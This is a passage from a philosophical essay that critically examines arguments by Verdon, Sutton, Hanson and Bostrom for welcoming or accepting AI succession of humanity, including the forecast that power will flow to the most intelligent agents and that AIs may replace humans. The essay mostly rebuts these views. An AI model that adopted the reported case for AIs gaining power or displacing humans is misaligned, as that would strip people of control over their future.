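In the same interview, Verdon called progress inevitable and said people cannot stop it. He also warned that a world government could stifle progress by centralising control of AI. He argued that pessimists may cause the disasters they dwell on, because people steer the world towards what they expect.

If nobody can stop the process, advice to help it can't change whether it happens. As the LessWrong essay observes, someone who falls out of an aircraft can't choose whether to obey gravity. If people *can* stop it, the universe's supposed preference is too weak to determine the outcome, and they need some other reason to let it continue. Thermodynamics can't be that reason, because every course of action obeys its laws. Even officials enforcing a worldwide ban on AI would use up free energy and produce entropy.

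Verdon could say that the outcome is fixed but people can change how soon it comes. Advice to accelerate would then make a difference, but he would have to explain why sooner is better. He does offer some good reasons to want certain technologies quickly, such as cures for disease and longer lives. But these are ordinary concerns for human welfare, so they would also justify slowing down wherever speed put more lives at risk than it saved.

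Verdon's slogan "accelerate or die" suggests a different defence. He says that people who build useful technology will pass on their genes and ideas, while those who retreat to a bunker will fade out. As self-interested advice, this makes sense even if the overall trend is unstoppable, because people can still choose to go along with it. The advice is agent-relative, since each person is advised to look after their own family, company or culture. But nobody gains an advantage if everyone speeds up together.

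The advice also assumes that acceleration preserves what people want to keep. Verdon says that a lineage that never changes will fall behind, but he admits that one that changes very fast loses its connection with what it used to be. Parents who want their family to last may have little reason to care about successors who share nothing with it, however well those successors compete.

### Would unconscious machines lose?

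An efficient machine that copied itself but felt nothing would satisfy the fitness criterion. In the notes, Verdon tells readers not to worry about "zombie" forms of higher intelligence, because they would be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage against conscious ones. He suggests that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain threshold, but he gives no evidence for this and does not explain how experience would help a machine compete.

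The best argument for his claim starts from human evolution. Humans are conscious, and brains use a lot of energy, so consciousness may well have helped our ancestors survive, or it may have come automatically with abilities that did. Either way, a machine with the same abilities might need to be conscious too.

That is possible, but evolution could only build on the nervous systems that animals already had, and engineers are not limited to those. Selection also acts only on what a system does and how much energy it uses. If two machines behave identically and use the same energy, they are equally fit, even if only one is conscious. Verdon therefore needs to show that unconscious machines would behave less effectively or use more energy. Nobody can test this until someone knows which physical processes produce experience.

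High intelligence doesn't always win either. Bacteria vastly outnumber humans, and a simple machine that copied itself quickly might displace a more intelligent one. Even if conscious machines did win, the outcome might not be good. Verdon himself describes pain as a signal that warns a creature of danger. If pain helps conscious machines compete, selection might fill the future with minds that suffer.

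Verdon's reassurance that conscious machines have the advantage is also hard to reconcile with his complaint, in the 2026 interview, that suffering is not objective from the standpoint of physics. If physics can't identify suffering, it can't identify consciousness in general, and he has no physical basis for the reassurance. That he offers it suggests he would regret a future of unconscious machines, and so does not think that capturing energy is enough to make a future good.

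### Verdon's position in 2026

Human welfare barely appears in the notes, but Verdon now talks about it often. He told Manifold that AI could make lives longer and healthier and improve everyone's quality of life. He wants a "symbiotic outcome" in which neither humans nor machines are parasites on the other. He added that biology is still "totally underexplored", since a human brain runs on about 20 watts and engineers might improve it a great deal. He also wants people to learn to value the persistence of machines, and machines to serve human aims.

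This is a softer position than the notes suggest, but Verdon has not given up the central idea. When Hsu described people who would not accept the loss of humanity whatever replaced it, Verdon said he understood them, because evolution gave us a wish to pass on our genes. He then asked them to set that wish aside and value all "lifelike matter" impartially. He expects some people to stay as they are and eventually die out. He thinks others will alter their genes or merge with machines, and purely artificial minds will exist alongside them. He says he is at peace with all these paths.

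Verdon has also shifted slightly on control, saying that he once favoured complete decentralisation but now thinks some balance is necessary. He still opposes regulating AI for now. He debated Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, in an exchange that a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026) rebroadcast in April. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* describes Buterin's alternative, "d/acc", as a call to accelerate more carefully to avoid losing control or concentrating power. The two men therefore share a fear of concentrated power, but Buterin sees it as a reason to be careful about which technologies to speed up.

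Verdon's nightmare is a world government that uses a single powerful AI to manipulate the population into consenting to anything. He told Manifold that he would rather die than let this happen. He objects partly because he thinks such a society would stagnate and be unable to deflect an asteroid, but he also called it "no way to live". Suppose the tyranny deflected the asteroid, outlasted every free society and captured more energy than any of them. By the measures Verdon takes from physics, it would be the better future. If he would still reject it, he values people's freedom for its own sake, and he needs a moral argument for that freedom, which he can't get from physics.

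## Richard Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable and should be welcomed

Like Verdon, Richard Sutton tells people to embrace the next stage of the universe, but he starts from a forecast about intelligence rather than thermodynamics. Sutton is a Canadian computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. He won the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for this work. He is still building AI. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he left the company Keen to work on a machine that learns in real time.

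He set out his argument in Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 podcast interview. It has four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

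Sutton concludes that succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable". Because this includes augmented humans, his forecast would come true even if people extended their own abilities with technology and stayed in charge, without any AI succession. Amii's *Richard Sutton's AI Week Keynote* (2022) similarly describes his goal as understanding intelligence well enough to "create (or become)" beings with more of it.

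### Testing the first three steps

Step one is true today, but people can restrain a technology without agreeing on everything else. Governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer while disagreeing about much else. The step also makes Sutton's conclusion conditional. If succession will happen because people can't coordinate, then people acting together could prevent it, even though no individual could. Sutton also opposes centralised control of AI, so he is asking people to preserve a condition on which his forecast depends.

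Step two has no deadline, and Sutton is much less certain when he gives dates. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear* reports that he put the chance of something like human-level AI at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040. He thinks today's language models fall short because they mimic people instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions. But succession may not require step two, because engineers might build a superintelligence without understanding how it works, just as breeders improved crops long before anyone knew about genes.

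Step three has some physical support. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out in *After Life* (1989) that neurons switch less than a thousand times a second, while computer components already switched billions of times. Go programs have also passed the best human players and kept improving. But "we won't stop" is also a forecast about people's choices.

Each of the four steps in Sutton's argument may be likely without the conclusion being inevitable. If each has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

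### Does power flow to the most intelligent?

Humans dominate many animals that are stronger and faster, which supports step four. The pattern is weaker within human societies. The physicists who designed the atomic bomb did not get to decide how governments used it, because the governments had the armies, the money and the legal authority.

Whether step four is falsifiable depends on what "intelligent" means. In his slides for *Creating Human-level AI*, Sutton defines intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". If we measured this by how often agents get what they want, step four would be nearly true by definition, like the claim that survivors survive. The word "computational" helps avoid this by separating intelligence from the other things an agent needs to achieve its goals, such as a body, property and allies. But it also means that a highly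 intelligent system could remain weak as long as people kept those other things to themselves.

A fair test of step four would need a time limit and a measure of intelligence that leaves out power. Suppose AI systems outperformed people at planning and at solving unfamiliar problems for fifty years, while people still owned nearly everything, decided what the systems could do and were able to switch them off. That would be strong evidence against step four. Sutton could answer that fifty years is too short, but he would then have to say how long is enough, because without a limit no observation could count against his claim.

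In *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Rifat recounts a 2023 discussion in which Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Sutton that history contains "virtually zero instances" of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. This seems too generous to humans, who have driven many species to extinction, often without meaning to. His claim is also about extermination, while step four is only about power. Sutton agreed with him, however, and said he wanted to find approaches that avoid dominance. If such approaches can work indefinitely, intelligence does not have to bring control.

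### Moravec's mind children

Sutton separates the question of how to feel about succession from his forecast that it will happen. He thinks people should feel proud, partly because they can regard AIs as their offspring.

This idea owes much to Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988). Moravec argued that humans have two inheritances, their genes and their culture, and that culture now changes far faster. Culture still depends on human bodies and brains, but once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, they can pass it on to one another without us. Moravec called this a "genetic takeover", in which the human race would be "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He compared the machines of his day to newborns that need a parent's constant attention. According to Platt's *Superhumanism*, he wasn't worried about what would happen when they grew up, because he expected the robots to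 love us.

But Moravec did not want to be only a proud parent. In *After Life*, he admitted that he found the thought of being upstaged "disappointing". He imagined humans staring stupidly at their machines as the machines tried to explain their discoveries in baby talk. To avoid this, he proposed moving human minds into computers. A robot surgeon would scan a thin layer of the brain, write a program that did the same job, let the patient compare the two by pressing a button, and then remove the layer. It would repeat this until the skull was empty and the mind was running on a machine.

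Some people in the AI industry now speak as if mind uploading were close. *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) describes a Silicon Valley dinner where the host told his guests that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically, because people could upload their minds instead. But if the uploaded program were only a copy, the patient would have died on the operating table, and humans would be replaced even under Moravec's solution.

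### Are AIs like children?

The comparison between AIs and children is right about some things. People who create AIs are responsible for how they behave and, if the AIs are moral patients, for how their lives go. Language models learn from human writing, so they inherit some human culture. Good parents also accept that their children will grow beyond their control. Sutton makes this point in IBM's *AIに学習を教えた男によれば、人間レベルの知能は思っているよりも近い*, an interview published in Japanese. He says that children learn kindness, fairness and cooperation when adults show them these qualities, and that AIs could do the same. He warns that if we treat AIs as enemies, we may give them every reason to resist us.

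However, AI successors might end humanity, whereas ordinary children continue it. Most people who are asked to be proud of AIs also have, or hope to have, human children or grandchildren, who would lose their place. Calling AIs our children does not make this any fairer to the human ones, just as a man who disinherits his daughter in favour of a more talented stranger is no fairer to her if he calls the stranger his son.

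The family resemblance is also weakest for the machines Sutton most wants to build. He criticises language models for imitating people and hopes to replace them with systems that learn from their own experience. Such systems would probably inherit less of our culture than a chatbot, and Moravec based the family relationship entirely on culture.

Upbringing also works differently. Children already care about affection and approval, and their parents can build on that. In reinforcement learning, a designer has to choose what counts as reward. Designers therefore have a power that parents lack, and more responsibility for the result.

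At a lecture in Singapore, reported in NUS's *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), Sutton said that people should change the world AIs live in, instead of changing the AIs, so that cooperation comes naturally to them. This could work while humans and AIs need each other. But if step four is right, AIs will eventually hold most of the power and resources, and humans will have little to offer in return for cooperation. People's safety would then depend on whether the AIs cared about them.

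Sutton told Patel that whether we see AIs as our offspring or as something alien is "our choice". This weakens his argument. If kinship is a choice, someone who rejects it isn't mistaken, and the comparison to offspring gives that person no reason to welcome succession. People can choose their kin by adopting, but no one can make that choice for all of humanity.

### From replication to design

Sutton also asks people to look beyond the human point of view to the universe as a whole. He describes four great stages: dust gave rise to stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing designed beings. Humans, animals and plants are replicators, which can make copies of themselves without understanding how they work. Parents, for instance, can have an intelligent child without knowing what intelligence is. Designers understand what they make, so they can improve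 it faster and in more ways. Sutton thinks people should be proud to bring about this change from replication to design.

This fits badly with the comparison with children, since it makes AIs admirable partly because they aren't made the way children are. It also assumes we will understand the AIs that succeed us. At present, developers can copy a language model exactly but can't fully explain how it works, which is very close to Sutton's description of a replicator. If systems like these took over, his forecast would come true, but the age of design might not have begun.

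Even a real age of design would not be good merely because it was new or came next. Sutton has good reason to admire understanding, but someone who shares his admiration can still ask whether the new designers would use their understanding to make lives better or worse.

### Why "inevitable" does not mean "good"

In the abstract of *The future of AI*, a talk he gave in February 2026, Sutton (2026) says that AI is the inevitable next big step in the universe's development, "in which case" people should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

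But a person's death is inevitable too. Although it may call for courage, its inevitability doesn't make it good or give a healthy thirty-year-old any reason to bring it forward. The thirty-year-old also still has things to decide, since people care a great deal about when they die, how much they suffer and what happens to their families afterwards.

Moravec himself compared succession with death. Robin Hanson quoted the passage with approval in *Re: Moravec article available* (2000), a message to an online discussion. Moravec argued that competition forces anything that survives to keep changing, so even an immortal person would slowly turn into something else, and ordinary death is just more abrupt. He concluded that since change is inevitable, people should embrace it. But he also listed benefits, such as better odds of survival and earlier discoveries, and a cost, the faster loss of what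 we are now. These are the reasons that matter, and people could weigh them differently.

In the same passage, Moravec said it makes "no ultimate difference" whether machines carry on our heritage alone or alongside us, because competition would eventually mould both into the same thing. Even if it did, that could take millions of years, and the lives that people and machines lead in the meantime would matter just as much as those at the end.

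Calling succession inevitable can also hide choices that people still have. They can influence when it happens. A child born in 2026 would be 14 if AIs took over in 2040, but 74 if they took over in 2100. People can also influence whether succession comes by agreement or by force, and whether the successors are augmented humans, machines with feelings or machines without them.

These choices are easiest to miss when the people making them talk as if they had none. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a conversation with an employee of a large AI company who was helping to build superintelligence and expected AI to rule humanity permanently. He told her that he would have preferred a different outcome, but that superintelligence was something "we cannot stop at this point". He may be right that his resignation would change little, but his company still decides what to train and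 when to release it.

### Patel's objections and Sutton's best reply

Patel accepted all four steps of Sutton's forecast but not the reassurance. He pointed out that the Nazis were human and that we would still worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis, so kinship with a successor is not enough reason to welcome it.

Sutton replied that most people have never had much influence over nation states or nuclear weapons. He made a similar claim in a podcast interview, *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place* (2024). He also told Patel that he was open to change because he thought the current state of the world was "pretty bad". Patel answered that a Russian who was unhappy with the tsar should still have asked what kind of change the Bolsheviks had in mind. This is a good answer, because being unhappy with the present is no guide to which future to choose.

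Sutton then asked how much control one species on one planet should have over the future. He warned against feeling entitled to that control because humans were here first. He also called it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go one's own way, because other people want different futures and will fight for them. But whoever trains an AI by reinforcement learning has to choose a reward, so developers can't avoid the decision by being modest. If everyone else stands back, a few companies will choose for them.

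Patel suggested a middle course. He said parents shouldn't plan for their son to become president, but can bring him up to be honest and to refuse to do harm. He called this "high integrity" and proposed it as a target for AI. Sutton had asked whether there are any values everyone can agree on, and Patel had said no, but that people can still give their children a good education. Sutton accepted the idea of teaching general principles. He added that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", and called this a very important point.

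This is Sutton's best reply. He objects to anyone who wants to dictate the whole future, but he doesn't claim that every succession would be good. Early in the conversation he allowed that some outcomes would be bad, and he later said that people should try to make the future good.

Succession can hardly be both voluntary and inevitable, though, because people can't refuse something they can't prevent. Sutton could say that individuals would still be free to remain as they are and live under human rule. But that freedom would last only if the most powerful agents respected it, and step four gives no reason to expect they would. The outline of his *Creating Human-level AI* slides lists sharing power as "the hard problem".

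### Is this a fitness criterion?

Sutton predicts that the most capable agents will prevail, which is close to predicting that the fittest will. But he does not hold the fitness criterion, because he praises succession partly for other reasons. He also values understanding, design, cooperation and voluntary change. If an AI conquered the world by force and filled it with copies of itself that understood nothing about how they worked, his prediction would be correct, but most of what he hopes for from succession would be missing.

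He was less careful in Singapore, where, according to NUS, he described the outcome of AI development as an "unalloyed good". But he told Patel that some outcomes would be bad, so he needs a standard other than success for telling good successors from bad ones.

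## Robin Hanson's case for adaptive descendants

Robin Hanson starts from what people want to last, rather than from where the universe is heading. He argues that anyone who hopes to shape the distant future needs to understand natural selection. He also argues that AIs will be humanity's main descendants, and that people who fear them for being strange are making an evolutionary mistake. The claim about natural selection is fairly modest, but it supports the claims about AI much less than it may seem to.

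### Promoting something after you die

Hanson calls his proposal "Neo Social Darwinism". In a post on Overcoming Bias, he argues that to promote something (X) long after your death, you must promote something now (Y) that either lasts that long or leads to something else (Z) that does. Y or Z must then tend to promote X.

For example, X might be open intellectual inquiry, which Hanson says in *My Politics* (2026) is the part of modern culture he would most like to save. Y could be a university, and Z the scholars its graduates go on to train. The plan works only if such universities keep attracting students and money, and if later scholars still care about open inquiry. Hanson thinks natural selection is our main account of what lasts and what changes, so it can help you choose Y and Z. Since you want X, people like you are the most likely to want it in future, so one common way to promote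 X is to increase their number.

Someone could reply that they don't care about the distant future. Hanson compares such a person to a drug addict who seeks pleasure now even though it will kill them within months. But the addict loses years of their own life, while a person who cares only about the next fifty years loses nothing they care about by ignoring what comes after. Hanson himself says that few people care much about the future after they are gone, except where it affects their children or grandchildren.

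It is also unclear how much useful guidance we can draw from selection. Samuel Bagg argues in *When will a Darwinian approach be useful for the study of society?* that even if every social practice were an adaptation, this would rarely help social scientists. A biologist studying an animal's behaviour can check a short list of functions, such as finding food or avoiding predators. Far more pressures act on a cultural practice, and researchers can seldom run experiments to separate them. Bagg is writing about existing practices, and predicting future ones is harder still. Hanson offers his book *The Age of Em*, about a world of emulated human brains, as evidence that useful long-range prediction is possible. But nobody has yet emulated a human brain, so we can't yet check whether the book's predictions are right.

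### Means or end?

Hanson admits that his argument treats selection only as a means to a goal, X, and that X can be anything. An opponent of AI succession can therefore use the argument too. If X is the survival of humanity, the advice is to find out what threatens humanity and build institutions that will last long enough to protect it.

Hanson also claims that, for people who use his approach, evolving well "will seem a lot like an ultimate end". Evolution affects the pursuit of almost any long-term goal, and he thinks people are bad at telling important means from ends. He similarly told the AI researcher Katja Grace that people don't know whether they want profits in order to be liked or want to be liked in order to make profits. Frank Lantz paraphrases their conversation in *Tales from the Drift Wars*.

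He may be right about the psychology. Some people save money for so long that they forget what they were saving for. But most of us think they have made a mistake, and the mistake matters when the means and the end conflict. Suppose a supporter of open inquiry can help one of two communities:

| | Chance of surviving 500 years | Chance of still allowing open inquiry if it survives | Chance that open inquiry lasts there |
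|---|---|---|---|
| Strict community | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Open community | 30% | 80% | 24% |

Someone who remembers why they wanted a community to survive will help the open community, but if they start treating survival itself as the goal, they will help the strict one and probably lose what they set out to save.

In *The End of Culture*, Hanson goes further and recommends changing people's values to make them care more about adaptation. One of his ideas is to create markets that estimate how well a small group will adapt, then reward its leaders when the estimate rises and fire them when it falls. Hanson could consistently recommend changing people's values even if he valued adaptation only as a means, provided he thought that people who valued it for its own sake would be better at preserving other things. But leaders who answered only to such a market would have good reason to suppress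 open inquiry whenever it lowered the estimate.

### Cultural drift

Hanson is interested in adaptation because he fears that modern culture is becoming less adaptive, as he explained to Ivan in *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*. He regards cultural evolution as a form of natural selection. He pictures cultures as a cloud of points in a space, and the ways of life that work as a region of that space. As technology and other conditions change, the region moves, and some of the cultures must move with it or all of them will die out. They are more likely to keep up if there are many of them, they don't wander much at random, the region moves slowly, and leaving it is quickly punished.

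Hanson says that in 1700 the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, each with about a thousand people. They changed slowly and lived close to starvation, so a village that adopted a harmful marriage custom might disappear and its neighbours absorb what was left. Nation-building then reduced the number of cultures to one or two hundred, and elites around the world now share something close to a single culture. Cultures also change faster now, and wealth protects people from the consequences of bad customs.

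Hanson sees falling birth rates as one result of cultural drift. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he predicts that the population will shrink and that innovation will stop after a little over half a century's worth of further progress at past rates. He calls the drift plausible but not obvious. But "adaptive" can mean two things, as a reader of *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* complained. A culture can spread by winning converts even if its members have few children. By that measure, the elite culture Hanson worries about has been one of the most successful in history. Its survival depends on continuing to recruit people from more fertile groups.

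Hanson hopes that AI could solve the problem of drift. People could make digital minds faster than the economy grew, so wages would fall until the minds earned barely enough to keep running. Poverty, disease and war could then destroy the minds' less successful cultures, as they once destroyed less successful human cultures. He says this would require people not to protect AIs from capitalism out of love, or tie them to human culture out of fear. He counts the possible end of drift as a reason to prefer digital minds. But he also presumes that future AIs will be conscious, so his solution could leave vast numbers of conscious minds living at the edge of survival. He would need to explain why adaptation is worth so much hardship.

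Drift threatens our culture rather than fitness in general. If our civilisation falls because it adapted badly, better-adapted ones will replace it, and selection will have worked normally. Hanson regrets this prospect because the new civilisations would "throw away much of what we cherish". Yet he values AIs even though he expects them to overpower their ancestors and disagree with them. The people of a new civilisation would at least be human, and many would be our relatives. To explain why he regrets one replacement and accepts the other, he needs to show that AIs would be our heirs in some way that matters more than being human or related to us.

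### What counts as a descendant?

In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson calls future AIs "literally our descendants". He defines a person's "genes" as whatever parts of them code for their behaviour and their descendants' behaviour. He says most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. According to Hanson, developers are now giving AIs tendencies to value things like laughter, friendship, music and democracy. He expects those AIs to help build the next ones, which will tend to inherit the same features.

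There are at least four things that might make one being another's descendant, and they often come apart:

| | Genes | Culture | Values | Causal origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A grandchild who rejects the family's way of life | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| An adopted child who embraces it | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| An AI that learns from human writing | No | Partly | Uncertain | Yes |
| A simple machine that people build to copy itself | No | No | No | Yes |

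Hanson's emphasis on culture is reasonable, given the problems with the other criteria. Causal origin alone would make the copying machine our descendant, and DNA alone would exclude an adopted child, whom most people regard as family. Shared values don't seem enough either, because an alien species could happen to agree with us without descending from us. Culture fits the adopted child, and it gives AIs that learn from human writing a better claim than the copying machine.

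But it is uncertain how much such AIs would inherit from us. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that AIs trained to fit into the human economy will have values like ours. A person can learn the manners of a workplace without caring about its purpose, and an AI might do the same.

Hanson could answer that descent requires only that each generation inherit something from the one before. Humans are descended from fish in this way, although we have little in common with them, and the AIs of the far future may well be descended from us. But descent in this sense is not much of a reason to care about those AIs, just as a fish that could foresee humanity would have no obvious reason to be pleased about it.

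### Whose fitness?

According to Hanson, natural selection "does not approve" of people who favour their own generation over later ones, by which he means that it tends to spread instincts for helping one's descendants. Most people who oppose AI succession already have these instincts. They want there to be human generations after them, so they aren't favouring their own generation over later ones.

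Suppose each lineage should promote its own fitness. A woman has four grandchildren, each of whom carries about a quarter of her DNA, so together they carry the equivalent of one full copy. If AIs replace humanity, that total falls to zero, and she has failed by the standard of her own genes, however fit the AIs are.

Hanson would want to count a grandmother's cultural legacy too. If an AI inherits its culture equally from eight billion people, her share is one eight-billionth, so eight billion such AIs would equal one full copy of her. Digital minds might be easy to copy, and a trillion of them would amount to 125 copies of her. But this calculation treats a trace of her culture in a machine as interchangeable with a share of her DNA in a grandchild, and few grandmothers would accept that trade. Alternatively, traits such as laughter could count as fully hers wherever they appear, but then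 every human child already carries them, and her legacy would be safe without any AIs.

Even if AIs count as a person's descendants, she would usually have more descendants if the AIs lived alongside her grandchildren instead of replacing them. Concern for her own fitness supports replacement only if coexistence would leave her with fewer descendants overall.

Hanson compares fear of AI with fear of space settlement. He thinks it would be a mistake for people on Earth to stop anyone from leaving because settlers would one day outnumber those who stayed, since the settlers would be Earth's descendants too. He allows an exception for people who expect their own descendants to be less suited to space than others'. But with AI, that exception covers nearly everyone who has or wants children, because those children will be biological.

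Fitness is a clear reason for succession only if the spread of fitter agents is good no matter whose descendants they are. Neo Social Darwinism can't support this agent-neutral claim, because Hanson's argument gives people a reason to care about fitness only as a means to whatever they want to promote. If they want their family or humanity to survive, a fitter replacement would defeat that goal. The view that fitness is good in itself is a separate moral position, and it still faces Moore's open question of whether what is fitter is actually good.

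Hanson's ideal may be growth. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson tells Grace he fears people will control their descendants so tightly that civilisation never leaves the solar system and slowly decays. He would rather have descendants who spread across a million galaxies, even if they were very strange to us and had very different values from ours. This ideal is recognisable, but it doesn't follow from natural selection, and someone who wants human descendants to do the exploring can share part of it.

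Hanson also says that only 10% of his followers on X favoured policies that resist Darwinian outcomes. The poll was informal and drew on his own followers, so it is weak evidence of what other people think. Some respondents may also have pictured an outcome in which their own side wins.

### "If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?"

Hanson also argues that people who fear change through AI should, to be consistent, fear all change in their descendants. This argument doesn't depend on valuing fitness. He made it in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson, 2025), his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

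Hanson summarises their book as arguing that how a mind evolved or was trained reveals little about what it will want in new circumstances. For example, it would have been hard to predict from human evolution that people would like ice cream or the sweetener sucralose. Similarly, nobody can know what the successors of today's AIs will want once they are powerful enough to kill us, and most of the things they might want would lead them to do so. Minds that feel joy or have any other value are also rare among possible minds, so the AIs' own lives would probably contain little of value.

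Hanson replies that this argument proves far too much, because human descendants will also change through selection and training. If nobody can predict what changed minds will want, we should fear our human descendants too, and prevent any large, powerful group of them from existing. He also doubts that joy is rare or that we can learn nothing about later behaviour from training. He thinks people might have a long time to respond to AIs' behaviour and reward what they like, rather than a single early chance to shape them.

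Some people told Hanson that the difference with AI is speed. He answered that human culture can also change quickly, and that he isn't sure why clock time should matter rather than how much the creatures involved experience. But he overlooks the people alive during the change. A transformation that takes ten calendar years happens to today's children, however many generations of AIs it contains. Others said that human desires are harder to reshape than those of AIs. Hanson sees much less difference, because culture already makes people very adaptable.

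The best answer to Hanson is that past changes in values took place within a shared human nature, and a change brought by AI may not. In another conversation that Lantz paraphrases, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz says he would be mostly content with a galaxy-wide civilisation that had the values of China in 2000 BC. He attributes this to the particular way biological humans work. A reader of *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* points to things people have enjoyed across cultures, such as music, a good meal and a child's laughter. The reader also argues that raising children well usually works because the structure of the human brain limits what they can learn to become. An AI with a different structure might respond very differently to the same upbringing.

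Hanson can point to large changes in human values. People have abandoned their ancestors' gods, and care less about family lineage and more about romance. But all these people felt pain, grew up dependent on others and lived in bodies much like ours. Their history shows how far values can move while those conditions stay the same, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens to values when those conditions change.

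One limit of this answer is that nobody knows how much of human nature an AI can learn from human writing, and it might be a lot. Hanson is also right that being made of silicon is not what matters. Humans who redesigned their own brains could lose the same common ground, so anyone who relies on this answer should worry about them too.

Carlsmith points out that we could also meet Hanson's demand for consistency by worrying about human change as well as AI. If human values, left alone, would drift until our descendants cared about nothing we think worthwhile, that is a reason to steer human change too, not to worry less about AI. Hanson often asks whether we are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't force their values on us. As with Verdon's appeal to ancestral species, our gladness shows little, since beings created to maximise suffering would be glad too. Carlsmith thinks a better test is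 whether the Greeks, after reflection, would be glad they had left us free to differ. If someone had persuaded Aristotle that slavery is wrong, he might have welcomed its abolition. But Hanson thinks argument has played little part in changing values, and he seems to think the Greeks would reject ours even after reflection. If so, it is hard to see why their example should make us welcome values that we would reject after reflection.

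Hanson's strongest reason for letting descendants differ is that preventing it would require dangerous power. In a 2012 comment on "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", he was wary of the global control needed to stop any team from creating descendants without "officially approved values". This danger is serious and counts against some ways of controlling AI. But it doesn't show that the future would be good without control, and it is a weaker objection to a limited delay. Another reader of the Grace discussion observed that people could study how values change for far more than ten years and still have almost all of the next billion years left.

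### No guarantee against atrocity

Hanson can't guarantee that Neo Social Darwinism will never recommend genocide, though he expects retaliation and the loss of possible allies to make atrocities bad strategy. Neither risk would restrain AIs that had nothing to fear from humans and little to gain from working with them.

Hanson also argues that a culture can benefit from keeping to its principles even when breaking them would bring some advantage. But a commitment is most useful to others when they can rely on it completely. If a neighbour promises not to kill you unless the benefits become large enough, that promise makes you very little safer. So even on strategic grounds, people have some reason to hold a principle without recalculating its benefits.

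Hanson doubts that people whose morality guarantees it will never recommend genocide will always obey it, and he says cultural evolution may continue long after their principles are gone. Both may be true, but neither is a reason to abandon the principles now. A doctor who suspects that a future government will bring back torture still has every reason to refuse to take part in it today. If she wants the rule against torture to last, she should be able to use Neo Social Darwinism to work out how to protect it.

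## Bostrom's and Hendrycks's warnings about selection

Robin Hanson hopes that competition among digital minds would weed out cultures that adapt badly. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) thought it could also eliminate play, friendship and perhaps consciousness, while life continued to grow more complex and intelligent.

Bostrom argues that we shouldn't trust evolution just because it has already produced minds, language and science. Survivors would see a good record however rare survival was. If life died out early on 999 of every 1,000 planets where it arose, anyone able to look back would still live on one of the exceptions. Even if the rise of intelligence was almost inevitable, the trend could still turn bad. Bostrom does not predict that it will, but he thinks we have no strong reason for confidence either way.

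### Outsourcers and drudges

Bostrom's first of two scenarios begins with the transfer of human minds into computers, which Moravec also imagined. Some uploaded people make many copies of themselves. Engineers then learn to divide minds into modules and to connect modules from different minds. An upload that needs arithmetic only for its accounts can rent a better arithmetic module than its own. Later it can hire modules for language, and even for decisions about its personal life. Uploads who prefer to do their own thinking, like people who knit their own cardigans, enjoy it but are less efficient, and the uploads that hire modules gradually outcompete them.

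In the end, nothing like a human mind may remain, only modules and vast networks of modules. Some would be much cleverer than any person, but perhaps none would be conscious. Bostrom compares them to multinational companies, which are highly complex but, most people assume, feel nothing beyond what the people in them feel. A world containing only such things could be immensely rich, with nobody there to benefit. For Bostrom, this world would be worthless because it had no conscious beings, human or machine, not because it ran on silicon.

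In the second scenario the workers are still conscious, but they spend their lives on dull, repetitive tasks, trying to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". People's tastes for jokes, love, sport and conversation were adaptive for our ancestors, but Bostrom sees no guarantee that they will stay adaptive.

Bostrom argues that the growth in wealth and freedom over the past two centuries does not refute his warning, because human desires have not caught up with our circumstances. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would spend his time donating to sperm banks, and few men do. Children also take about fifteen years to mature, whereas an upload could copy itself almost instantly and the copy would be an adult from the start. A population of uploads could outgrow the economy, as in Hanson's forecast, and leave each mind too poor to do anything but work.

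Play might survive if it advertised other strengths, as a peacock's tail shows that the bird is healthy enough to carry it. Bostrom can't rule this out, but he doubts it. Many displays exist to attract mates, and minds that copy themselves don't need mates. They could also prove their abilities more easily by letting an auditor inspect them. And some displays have little value in themselves, such as macho posturing that ends in gang violence.

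### What a small handicap does over time

Bostrom gives no growth rates, but simple numbers show how little the competition has to favour the drudges. Suppose that two types of agent start with equal resources. The drudges grow 10% a period. The others, whom Bostrom calls "eudaemonic" agents, spend a little on things they enjoy and grow 9.8%. After n periods, the drudges' lead is

(1.10 / 1.098)ⁿ

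which is about 6 to 1 after 1,000 periods and about 9,000 to 1 after 5,000. If the world had room for only a million units of resources, the eudaemonic agents would hold about 140,000 of them at the first date and about 110 at the second. A population that grows 10% a day doubles in about a week, which is slower than Bostrom thinks possible for uploads. At that speed, 5,000 periods would take less than fourteen years.

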